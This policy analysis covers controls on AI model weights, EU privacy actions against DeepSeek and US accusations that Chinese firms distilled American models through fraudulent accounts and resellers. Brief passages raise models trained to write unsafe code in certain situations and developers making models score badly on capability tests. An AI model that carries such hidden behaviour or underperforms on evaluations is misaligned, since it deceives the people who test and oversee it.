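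Encryption software tested that principle in the 1990s. The US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it, and posting a program on the internet counted as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. Officials told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued.

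In *Bernstein v. United States*, a district judge ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. In 1999, two of three appeals court judges agreed that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it takes place. They objected in particular to officials' wide discretion and the lack of firm deadlines and court review.

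The rules had also become hard to defend on practical grounds. They allowed people to export source code printed in a book but not the same code on a disk. In 1997 supporters of the encryption program PGP shipped its code out of the country in printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

The precedent is weaker than people sometimes suggest, because the appeal court withdrew its opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. In January 2000 the government relaxed its rules to let people post encryption source code after notifying officials, and the rehearing never took place. Later that year another appeal court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in controlling it.

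The government has never given up its side of the argument, and the 2025 document that created 4E091 repeats a note that the United States controls encryption software "because of its functional capacity, and not because of any informational value". The government could write a similar note for model weights, probably with a better case, because programmers read one another's source code but nobody reads billions of weights to find out what another person thinks. However, researchers study published weights to learn how models work, and releasing a model is a normal way to share a scientific result. The encryption cases concerned source code, so they do not settle whether the government's argument holds for weights.

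A right to publish weights would protect only people who want to publish them. It would not help a thief, and it would do little for a company that wants to send a secret file to one foreign customer. Because 4E091 applied only to unpublished weights, it avoided most of the constitutional problem. The odd result was that an American developer could legally give its strongest model to everyone in the world, including the Chinese army, by publishing it, but needed a licence to sell a private copy to a Swiss bank.

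### A distilled student under the rule

The rule explained how to count training operations. When a simple layer with N weights processes one piece of data, it performs one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N. Training on a set of tokens therefore takes about

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A student model might have 32 billion parameters, like the largest of the Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. If its base model was trained on 18 trillion tokens, pretraining took 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. If the distillation used 4 billion tokens, roughly the size of R1's training set, one pass through them adds 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion, or about 8 × 10²⁰ operations.

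| Training | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on 4 billion tokens | 8 × 10²⁰ | 0.0008% |
| Pre-training of DeepSeek-V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3% |
| Pre-training of the student's 32-billion-parameter base | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.5% |
| Further training allowed on a published model | at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 25% |
| Threshold of 4E091 | 10²⁶ | 100% |

The figure for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base with R1, counts only the 37 billion parameters that the mixture-of-experts model uses for each token. So even the teacher was far below the threshold, and slightly below its student's base model.

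A developer would have to train a 32-billion-parameter model on about 520 trillion tokens, 29 times as many as in the example, to reach 10²⁶ operations. A threshold that high is very unlikely to cover a model that fits on a gaming graphics card, however capable the model is.

BIS anticipated that a developer might use a strong model (the teacher) to train another (the student), so it included a test for synthetic, or model-generated, data. If more than 10% of the student's training operations used unpublished data from one model, the operations spent generating that data counted towards the student's total. If the teacher's weights were also unpublished, all the operations used to train the teacher counted too. A student could therefore exceed the threshold just because its closed teacher did. Using several closed teachers did not avoid the test, because the rule counted the training operations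 of the one that had taken the most.

But the 10% threshold applied to all the student's training, including pre-training. In the example, distillation accounts for about 0.02% of the operations. The student would have to train on roughly 2 trillion tokens of the teacher's output, 500 times as many as in the example, before the teacher's training counted. DeepSeek's results suggest that a developer can pass on a good deal of mathematical and programming ability with far fewer tokens. The developer could also exclude the generated data from the calculation by publishing it, or remove the student from 4E091 by publishing its weights.

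The allowance for further training leads to the same answer. If the student is built on an open-weight model, the developer can add at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ training operations, more than 30,000 times the amount in the example.

The threshold relied on a link between training computation and ability, which distillation weakens. A student model benefits from the computation used to train its teacher, but that computation adds little to the student's own total. BIS recognised that better measures of ability might appear and promised to consider them. A rule based on test scores would have covered more student models, but the government would have had to test models held by foreign companies, and developers would have had a reason to make their models score badly.

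### What happened to the rule

In its May 2025 announcement, the Commerce Department called the policy behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The department said dropping the rule would help keep the United States at the forefront of AI, and it promised to publish a replacement. Jeffrey Kessler, who led BIS, wanted to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries, according to Jenner & Block. The Biden administration had described its own aims in similar terms, so the disagreement was largely about how many countries to trust and how much paperwork to require of them.

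The announcement left the future of the weights control unclear. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) noted that the new measures did not address some parts of the old rule, which had covered closed weights as well as chips. The instruction not to enforce applied to the whole rule, which Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists as including 4E091, the weights control. It was less clear how much of the rule BIS meant to repeal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) listed the planned change under the title "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", which suggests the whole rule. But Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that BIS's description of the plan referred to rescinding "portions". BIS sent a final version to the White House for review on 26 February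 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later.

The old rule therefore stayed in the regulations. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the May announcement. Commerce replied that it had only begun to repeal the rule and was using its normal discretion over enforcement. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO agreed that repeal had only begun but rejected the claim of normal discretion, because Commerce had set aside the entire rule for everyone rather than deciding which violations to pursue first. GAO concluded that this decision was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect, and that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in force.

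GAO's decision did not require Commerce to enforce the rule. Congress could pass a resolution cancelling the non-enforcement policy, but the president would have to sign it or Congress would have to override a veto. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule. The government has five years to bring a case, so a company that sends controlled weights abroad without a licence could face penalties under a later administration. The company could argue that it had relied on the announcement. In August 2026, the eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* still contained the exception for allied companies, including its terms for model weights.

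### The case for and against the rule

BIS argued mainly that if the strongest weights spread in stages, the government would have time to study the risks of each generation and develop protections before the next group of countries received it. The delay would have been short, because the control on a closed model lapsed once open models caught up. Even a few months could have been useful, but the rule did not require anyone to spend them fixing software flaws or doing similar work, and foreign users could use the same model through an API from the start.

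I think the security standards are the stronger part of the case. Companies have commercial reasons to protect their weights, but if a hostile state steals them, some of the harm falls on others. A common standard, checked each year by outsiders, would have given allied data centres a clear goal and made it harder for a company to win customers by skimping on security. Without enforcement, though, companies can ignore those standards.

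The case against the rule is that it would have pushed other countries towards open models, many of them Chinese. An Indian bank that wanted to run a powerful model on its own servers could not have counted on getting a closed American one above the threshold, but it could have downloaded an open one from DeepSeek or Alibaba without needing permission. Once the bank had built its software around that model, an American company might have struggled to win its business, even after the control lapsed.

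This effect may have been smaller than critics feared. According to BIS, developers already guarded their most advanced closed weights closely, so few foreign customers would have received a copy anyway. The rule also let American and allied companies run controlled models in their own secure data centres in India, where Indian customers could have used them. It would have most affected customers who insisted on holding the weights themselves, for instance because they feared that a foreign government might one day cut them off. The rule would have given such customers in India, Switzerland and Poland more reason to worry, because it left those countries off the list of trusted countries.

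*The Open Weight Paradox* makes a different criticism, that the exemptions left the control on weights largely symbolic. This is fair for open models and small distilled students, which the rule hardly affected, but less fair for the requirements on foreign data centres, which would have applied to the closed models that a foreign state had most reason to steal.

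## Italy's block on DeepSeek and the limits of residency rules

The AI Diffusion Rule was meant to control weights leaving the United States. Countries that use foreign AI have often worried instead about where their residents' personal data goes. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted on this concern within days of R1's release. Its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) imposed a "definitive limitation" on how two DeepSeek companies could process the data of people in Italy. This amounted to a ban on the DeepSeek service there, but Italians could still download R1's weights.

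### The Italian order

The Italian consumer organisation Altroconsumo had complained about DeepSeek's terms and practices, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*. On 28 January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected, where they got it and what legal basis they had for using it. They had 20 days to answer but replied the next day. They said they had not entered the Italian market and didn't plan to, had removed the app from the Italian app stores, and were not subject to EU data protection law. The Garante called this reply completely insufficient in its press release *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

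On 30 January its staff confirmed that the app was no longer in Apple's and Google's stores. The website still worked, and people with existing accounts could log in.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it. The Garante had no doubt that DeepSeek did this, and found several breaches.

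| GDPR article | What it requires | What the Garante found |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A lawful basis for each use of personal data | The privacy policy did not give one for each use |
| 12, 13 and 14 | Clear information for users | The policy was incomplete and only in English |
| 27 | A representative in the EU | DeepSeek had not appointed one |
| 31 | Cooperation with the regulator | The reply left the main questions unanswered |
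| 32 | Secure processing | DeepSeek stored the data in China without the required safeguards |

Storage in China was therefore only one of several complaints, and DeepSeek could have resolved most of the others by translating documents, adding missing information and hiring a representative.

The order applied to personal data that the two companies processed through their service. If an Italian runs downloaded weights on a home computer, DeepSeek receives no data, so the order has nothing to limit. datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* noted at the time that anyone could freely use and modify the model and its code.

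The limitation has no end date. The Garante also opened an investigation and reserved the right to take further measures, but it does not appear to have announced a final decision. Italy's competition and consumer authority opened a separate case in June 2025 because DeepSeek allegedly failed to warn users that its answers could be false. It closed the case after accepting binding commitments, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026). PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) explains that the commitments concern warnings to Italian users and that the authority imposed no fine. DeepSeek made these commitments within a year of telling the Garante that it did not operate in Italy.

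### Berlin's request to Apple and Google

In Germany, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) based its case against DeepSeek on the transfer of data to China. The EU has not formally recognised China's data protections as adequate, so Article 46 of the GDPR requires companies that send personal data there to provide safeguards. The commissioner, Meike Kamp, said that DeepSeek had offered no convincing evidence that German users' data was as well protected in China as in the EU, and that Chinese authorities had extensive rights to access data held by Chinese companies.

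On 6 May 2025 Kamp's office asked DeepSeek to either withdraw its apps from the German app stores, stop the transfers, or make them lawful. DeepSeek did none of these, and on 27 June the office reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. Privacy regulators in three other German states had worked with Berlin on the notice.

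Apple and Google have European subsidiaries that regulators can fine, unlike DeepSeek, which had no establishment in the EU. But an Article 16 notice only obliges a platform to review the content and decide what to do. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions whether app stores should settle complex disputes about data transfers, and warns that an app could become illegal in one EU country and stay available in another. It is unclear whether either company removed the app in Germany. Even if both had, Germans could still have used the website or downloaded the weights.

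The Star's *Berlin data protection authority joins moves against DeepSeek* (2025) lists South Korea, Taiwan and Australia among the other governments that had already acted against DeepSeek.

### Data, sites and providers

A residency rule can require data to be stored in the country, for instance by making hospitals keep patient records there. It can also require processing to take place in a data centre inside the country, perhaps one that the government has inspected. Or it can exclude service providers that answer to a foreign government. An American cloud company with a data centre in Frankfurt can satisfy a storage rule by keeping German data in Germany, but US law can still require the company to hand that data over. A rule about providers would address this by excluding the company.

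The GDPR lets data leave the EU if it stays protected, so it is not a strict residency rule. But for a company that stores all its data in China and cannot show adequate safeguards, it has much the same effect as one.

None of these rules restricts the model itself, only what happens to the text that users type into it.

### A hospital with its own copy

A hospital in Milan might want a model to draft discharge letters from patients' records. If staff pasted the records into DeepSeek's app, the records would go to China. The hospital could instead download DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and run it on its own server. If a record is 10,000 tokens long and a letter 500, a machine as fast as Axel Labs' would take about 15 seconds to read the record and 12 to write the letter. In 24 hours, it could draft about 3,200 letters, far more than even a large hospital needs.

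DeepSeek would receive none of the records and would not know that the hospital was using its model. The hospital would still have duties under the GDPR, such as having a lawful basis for using the records and keeping them secure. But once it had the weights, it could disconnect the server from the internet, and the records would never leave the building. This would satisfy even a very strict data residency rule.

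It also leaves no one in control of where the model is. The weights came from China without anyone in Italy approving them, and the 510 GB of files fit on a portable disk. A technician could take a copy home, or to another country, and neither government would have a record.

A strict residency rule can even make weights harder to contain, because a company has to run its model wherever the data must stay. If ten countries each required an American company to process their hospitals' records locally, the company would have to install its weights in all ten and protect ten more sites from thieves and disloyal staff. Confidential computing could reduce that risk.

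Politicians use the word "sovereignty" both for control over a nation's data and for control over who has a powerful technology. Running a model locally gives a country control over its data but makes it much harder to control who has the technology.

### How the EU AI Act reaches foreign models

The EU AI Act regulates models as well as data. Its duties for general-purpose models fall mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops a model or has it developed and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain its reading of these terms. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, whether through a download, an app, an API or a cloud service. A Chinese company that posts weights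 for Europeans to download can therefore be a provider without having an office or a server in Europe.

As a rough test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That compute threshold is a thousandth of the one in the US rule on weights, and models small enough to run on almost any computer can exceed it. For example, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10²³ operations (6 × 1.5 billion × 18 trillion).

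Providers must document how they made the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Open-weight models are exempt from the documentation duties and the representative requirement if the licence is free and lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and if the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use. Their providers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the training summary.

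The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk. Pre-training R1's base model took about a third of that. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

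Under the exemption, a foreign company that publishes a free model below the threshold doesn't need a representative in the EU, so the Commission may have nobody in Europe to pursue. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, but they have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025, such as R1, into compliance. The Act also lets the Commission order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but a recall can't remove the copies of published weights that people already have.

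Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Even then, the modifier only has to document the changes and the new training data. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

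The one-third test excludes nearly all distillation into an existing model. For the 32-billion-parameter base model in the previous section, the limit is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Training it on three passes through 4 billion tokens of a teacher's answers takes about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.2% of the limit. By this measure, DeepSeek did not become the provider of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model it trained on R1's answers, although the training made the model much better at mathematics. Quantising a model for a gaming card takes even less computation.

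### Why private users are hard to reach

Most of these duties don't apply to a person who downloads a model and uses it at home. That person has not placed anything on the market, and the AI Act's rules for users of AI systems exclude personal, non-professional activity. The GDPR similarly exempts purely personal or household use of data.

Even if legislators removed both exemptions, the authorities would have trouble finding offenders. A hosting site may record a download, but the user can get the same files from a copy hosted elsewhere or from a friend. Once the files are on a PC, the model needs no account and sends no queries over the internet, and the PC looks much like one running a game. The police could find the model by searching the machine, but they would need a reason to search it.

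Authorities can still punish people who use a model to commit crimes such as fraud or breaking into a computer. To do so they have to find the offender, usually after the harm is done, and where the model came from doesn't matter much.

### Bans on government devices

Governments have much more power over their own machines. In early 2025, executive officials in Texas, New York and Virginia restricted the use of DeepSeek, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). One executive order barred state employees from downloading or using DeepSeek's AI on government-issued devices, contractors from doing so on state equipment, and everyone from doing so over the state's wireless networks. Legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that also covered other Chinese models.

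The federal government followed with an order from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which became public in October 2026. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) gives the date of issue as 26 June, but *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives it as 24 July. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, unless CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, grants an exception. The order does not cover national security systems, but a December 2025 law had already restricted DeepSeek on some of those.

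Most of DHS's reasons concern data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, its service collects personal information, and Chinese law gives the state broad access to what companies hold. An agency that ran the weights on its own server would avoid all three problems. DHS also said that the models might contain malware or other security flaws, and running them locally wouldn't remove that risk. Weights can't send data anywhere on their own, but the software used to run them can, and a developer could train a model to write unsafe code in certain situations.

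The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", as Bot Mutiny quotes it. This goes beyond a residency rule because it can exclude a product that runs entirely in the United States. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, describes such products as a major tracking problem and notes that the ban does not apply to private computers or personal use.

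An agency can ask a supplier which model its product uses and make a false answer a breach of contract. Technical checks help less, because the weights of models distilled from R1 resemble those of the models they started from, not R1's. It is also debatable whether a product built on a distilled model counts as "developed using DeepSeek implementations".

### National programmes built on foreign weights

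Other governments and national institutions have built on foreign models. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, has based versions of SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages, on weights from Google, Meta and Alibaba. In September 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati company G42 released K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. People often call such projects "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can run and adapt without depending on a foreign company.

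Strong open-weight models are attractive because a country can download one for free and spend its money adapting it to local languages, laws and public services. The country can also keep its citizens' data at home, and no foreign company can cut off the copy it already has. That protection became more important after a US order in June 2026 closed two Anthropic models to foreigners.

A country that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using that model indefinitely, but it depends on a foreign developer to publish the next one. It also inherits the developer's choices, including gaps in the training data and possible hidden flaws. The chips are usually foreign too. Downloaded weights don't provide the researchers, data and large amount of computing power that a country needs to make its own frontier models.

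### Whom rules on use bind

Supporters of rules on use can point out that most sensitive data is held by organisations that are easy to regulate. A hospital can lose its licence, a bank is audited, and a government agency must follow procurement rules. Their staff can report violations, and courts can seize their assets. Under the GDPR, a company that ignores an order like the Garante's risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A hospital has little reason to take that risk when it can lawfully run a similar model on its own server.

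Critics answer that the people a government fears most are the least likely to comply. Criminal groups are not going to apply for an exception, and a foreign intelligence service can download the same weights as a hospital. Rules on use also do little to stop a private person from breaking them at home.

Both arguments are right, but they concern different aims. Residency rules can protect a population's data even with imperfect enforcement, because if 99% of hospitals obey, their patients are protected whatever the other hospitals do. A rule against using a model to attack computer networks can fail even if 99% of users obey it, because the remaining 1% may include everyone who wanted to carry out such an attack. Keeping a dangerous ability away from hostile users therefore requires action before the weights become public.

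## US accusations of large-scale distillation by Chinese companies

Keeping the weights unpublished does not prevent distillation. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their own models on answers from its closed-weight Claude models. It said the companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September three US agencies widened the accusation to six companies and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. If the agencies are right, cutting off access to American models would greatly delay Chinese AI development, though some AI researchers expect only a modest delay.

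### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. It said the three companies got around this restriction by buying access through resellers, which ran large networks of accounts and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

In a 10 June letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, of large-scale distillation. According to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026), the alleged distillation ran from 22 April to 5 June and used about 25,000 fake accounts.

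| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Work as an agent, programming, data analysis, operating a computer, understanding images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming as an agent, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | About 28.8 million | Reasoning as an agent, software engineering, long tasks |

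Anthropic attributed the first three campaigns by comparing network addresses, request metadata, and the infrastructure behind the accounts. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still active. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

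Anthropic's evidence of who sent the requests is fairly good, although only Anthropic has the full records. Its evidence of what the companies did with the answers is weaker, because it inferred the purpose mainly from the pattern of hundreds of accounts sending tens of thousands of similar prompts about one narrow skill. For MiniMax, it could also compare the timing of the requests with the company's product plans and the launch of the model that followed.

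Other American companies reported similar problems. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers, according to Just Security, an American journal on law and national security. Google described an attack on its Gemini models that used 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare's *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*.

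Anthropic updated its account on 10 September. Its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) puts the number of Chinese laboratories at seven, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and the electronics company Xiaomi.

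In April 2026 the White House said that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. DeepSeek had already disputed an earlier accusation that it used American companies' outputs to improve R1. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 study by an American think tank, notes that Alibaba has denied a separate allegation about the supply of AI chips.

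### The agencies' advisory and its dates

The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

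The agencies say the companies bought access to the models directly and through cloud providers, services that combine many models, and resellers known in China as "transfer stations", and that they shared paid subscriptions among teams of developers. SCSP points out that transfer station customers aren't necessarily distilling anything. People in China who just want to use Claude also need a reseller.

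Some of the advisory's claims conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before at least eight of the twelve came out. The earliest of these eight, Claude 3.7, appeared in February 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after the alleged distillation period had ended.

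The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025 and kept the names V3 and R1, so some of the listed models could have contributed to the updates. Those models came out too late to have helped produce the original R1, which people usually cite as the sign that China was catching up. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came out early enough, but the agencies don't say separately how much DeepSeek took from them.

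The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and use, so Moonshot did not need a fraudulent account to learn from it.

A second timing problem concerns the agencies' claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, its 2026 open-weight model. Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 in June 2026. By 22 July, a senior White House official was accusing Moonshot of distilling Fable for the newly released K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Moonshot would therefore have had about seven weeks at most to collect Fable's answers, train on them and finish the model.

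In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert argued in August that Fable 5 had probably had no effect on K3, because training on a teacher's answers is an early step in post-training and a developer then needs much more time to filter data and run reinforcement learning. Lambert writes the newsletter Interconnects and helped build Olmo 3, a fully open American model.

Fable 5 could still have made a small, late contribution to K3, since MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or the related Mythos models. In that case, according to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026), a rival company wanted to use Fable to improve its own model's hacking abilities, but the attempt reportedly failed because Fable refused to answer cybersecurity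 questions. The agencies may have secret evidence, but what they have published doesn't show that Fable 5 made K3 much better.

### How much the answers are worth

The agencies described distillation as the "critical core" of the six companies' development work. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party similarly concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models.

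Anthropic's figures suggest large differences between companies. In Interconnects, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is a lot of data for post-training, since Olmo 3's developers used about 20 billion tokens for the equivalent stage. At the same number of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges would come to roughly 290 to 720 billion tokens.

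Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next large model. That is less than a fifth as many as the 804,745 samples DeepSeek used to train the small models it distilled from R1. An exchange can be more useful than its length suggests if it teaches a model a skill it lacks, but a company could hardly build a frontier model on so few.

The disagreement is mostly about what happens after the student model has trained on the teacher model's answers. Beren Millidge, a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, argued on his blog in June 2026 that distilled data mainly gives reinforcement learning a starting point. He says the model then trains on its own attempts at problems with checkable answers, and that most of the improvement comes from this stage.

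Worked examples from a teacher model are a useful start because training that rewards correct attempts works only if the model gets some attempts right. Suppose a model attempts each hard problem 64 times. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the model will solve fewer than 1% of the problems even once, and there will be nothing to reward on the rest. If the teacher's examples raise the chance to 1 in 20, the model will solve about 96% of the problems at least once, and practice can then make the successes more frequent.

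Millidge gives several ways to get this start without distilling an American model. A company can have its own model try each problem many times, then train it on the correct solutions. It can also pay human experts to write solutions, as American companies do on a large scale. DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples, although this was less efficient and the model's writing was harder to follow. For these reasons, Millidge doesn't think being cut off from American models would greatly hamper Chinese developers.

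Javaheri and colleagues tested distillation and reinforcement learning, separately and together, on small models solving mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. Distillation made the student models more likely to solve a hard problem at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made them more reliable.

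In DeepSeek's own comparison, by contrast, distillation worked much better than practice for a 32-billion-parameter model. Much of the difference is probably due to the teachers. DeepSeek used a frontier model about twenty times the size of the student, while Javaheri and colleagues mostly used a 14-billion-parameter one. A developer stands to gain more from a teacher's answers the stronger the teacher is than the developer's own models.

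These results support Millidge's account of how distillation works, but they also suggest that learning from a teacher first has a lasting benefit. In the tests by Javaheri and colleagues, students that started with a teacher were still ahead after practice. A company that loses access to its teacher therefore loses that benefit unless it can find another teacher.

A company distilling a model may not need the strongest teacher. According to Lambert, developers of open reasoning models have had trouble using the most capable models as teachers, and often get better results from a smaller one. Open-weight models are also easier to learn from in some respects, because anyone can study and modify them. Millidge notes that Chinese companies already distil from each other, which American access restrictions do not cover.

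Lambert does think an American teacher model could help a good deal in one situation, when a developer moves into a field where US models are far ahead. The example is CritPt, a test of research-level physics. A few good solutions might give a Chinese model a start that would otherwise take much longer to achieve.

The technology blog Interconnected attributes the campaigns to a shortage of data. Its author, who visited leading Chinese laboratories in 2026, found no Chinese equivalent of the American firms that sell expert-written training data. Independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot therefore turned to distillation as a shortcut, while laboratories inside large companies could use data from their parent companies' other businesses. The author expected that cutting off distillation would set the independents back temporarily.

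Later events have weakened part of this explanation. The author thought it significant that Anthropic had not accused any laboratory inside a large company, but Anthropic then accused Alibaba and later Xiaomi. Companies with plenty of their own data evidently find distillation attractive too. But they may use it because it is cheap, so their use of it doesn't show that they need it.

In April, the White House took a more modest position than the agencies did in September. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the copies did not reproduce the full abilities of American models, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also suggested that the distilled models' abilities may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

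### No measurement in months

Neither side has measured how many months distillation saves. The cleanest test would be to train the same large model twice, once with answers from American models and once without, but only the accused companies could do that at full scale.

SCSP instead tracked the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The values are approximate because SCSP read them from a chart.

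| Date | Gap between US and Chinese frontiers |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | About 26 points |
| January 2025 | About 3 points |
| November 2025 | About 9 points |
| Mid-2026 (Fable 5 and Kimi K3) | 5 points |

The gap narrowed mostly before January 2025, and the agencies date the campaigns only from "at least late 2024". It then widened during 2025, when by their account the campaigns were well under way. The chart therefore doesn't support the claim that distillation was the main cause of China's progress. Distillation could still have had a large effect, because the gap might have widened further without it and the campaigns could have begun earlier. SCSP warns that the data can't separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese engineering.

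CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. This is a lag of about six months, but CAISI did not estimate how long the lag would have been without distillation.

Everyone in the dispute has some interest in the answer. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported export controls. Lambert builds open models, and Millidge's company distils from other models itself. The public evidence fits Lambert and Millidge's view better than the agencies', since nobody has shown that the Chinese companies depend on answers from American models, and they have several other sources. Cutting off their access would probably slow them down, especially in fields where the American lead is large.

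### Spotting abnormal use

Most individual requests in a distillation campaign look ordinary. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Model owners therefore look for groups of accounts that behave alike. The agencies recommend checking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and customers who claim to be small but use as much as a large business.

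A false alarm can get an honest customer's account suspended. If a service has 10 million honest accounts and its detector wrongly flags one in a thousand, it will suspend 10,000 honest customers while looking for a network of perhaps 25,000 fake accounts. Raising the detection threshold reduces wrongful suspensions but misses more fake accounts.

Anthropic has also tightened identity checks in its programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited these programmes most often. Applicants from small foreign universities may find it especially difficult to get access because their documents are harder to check.

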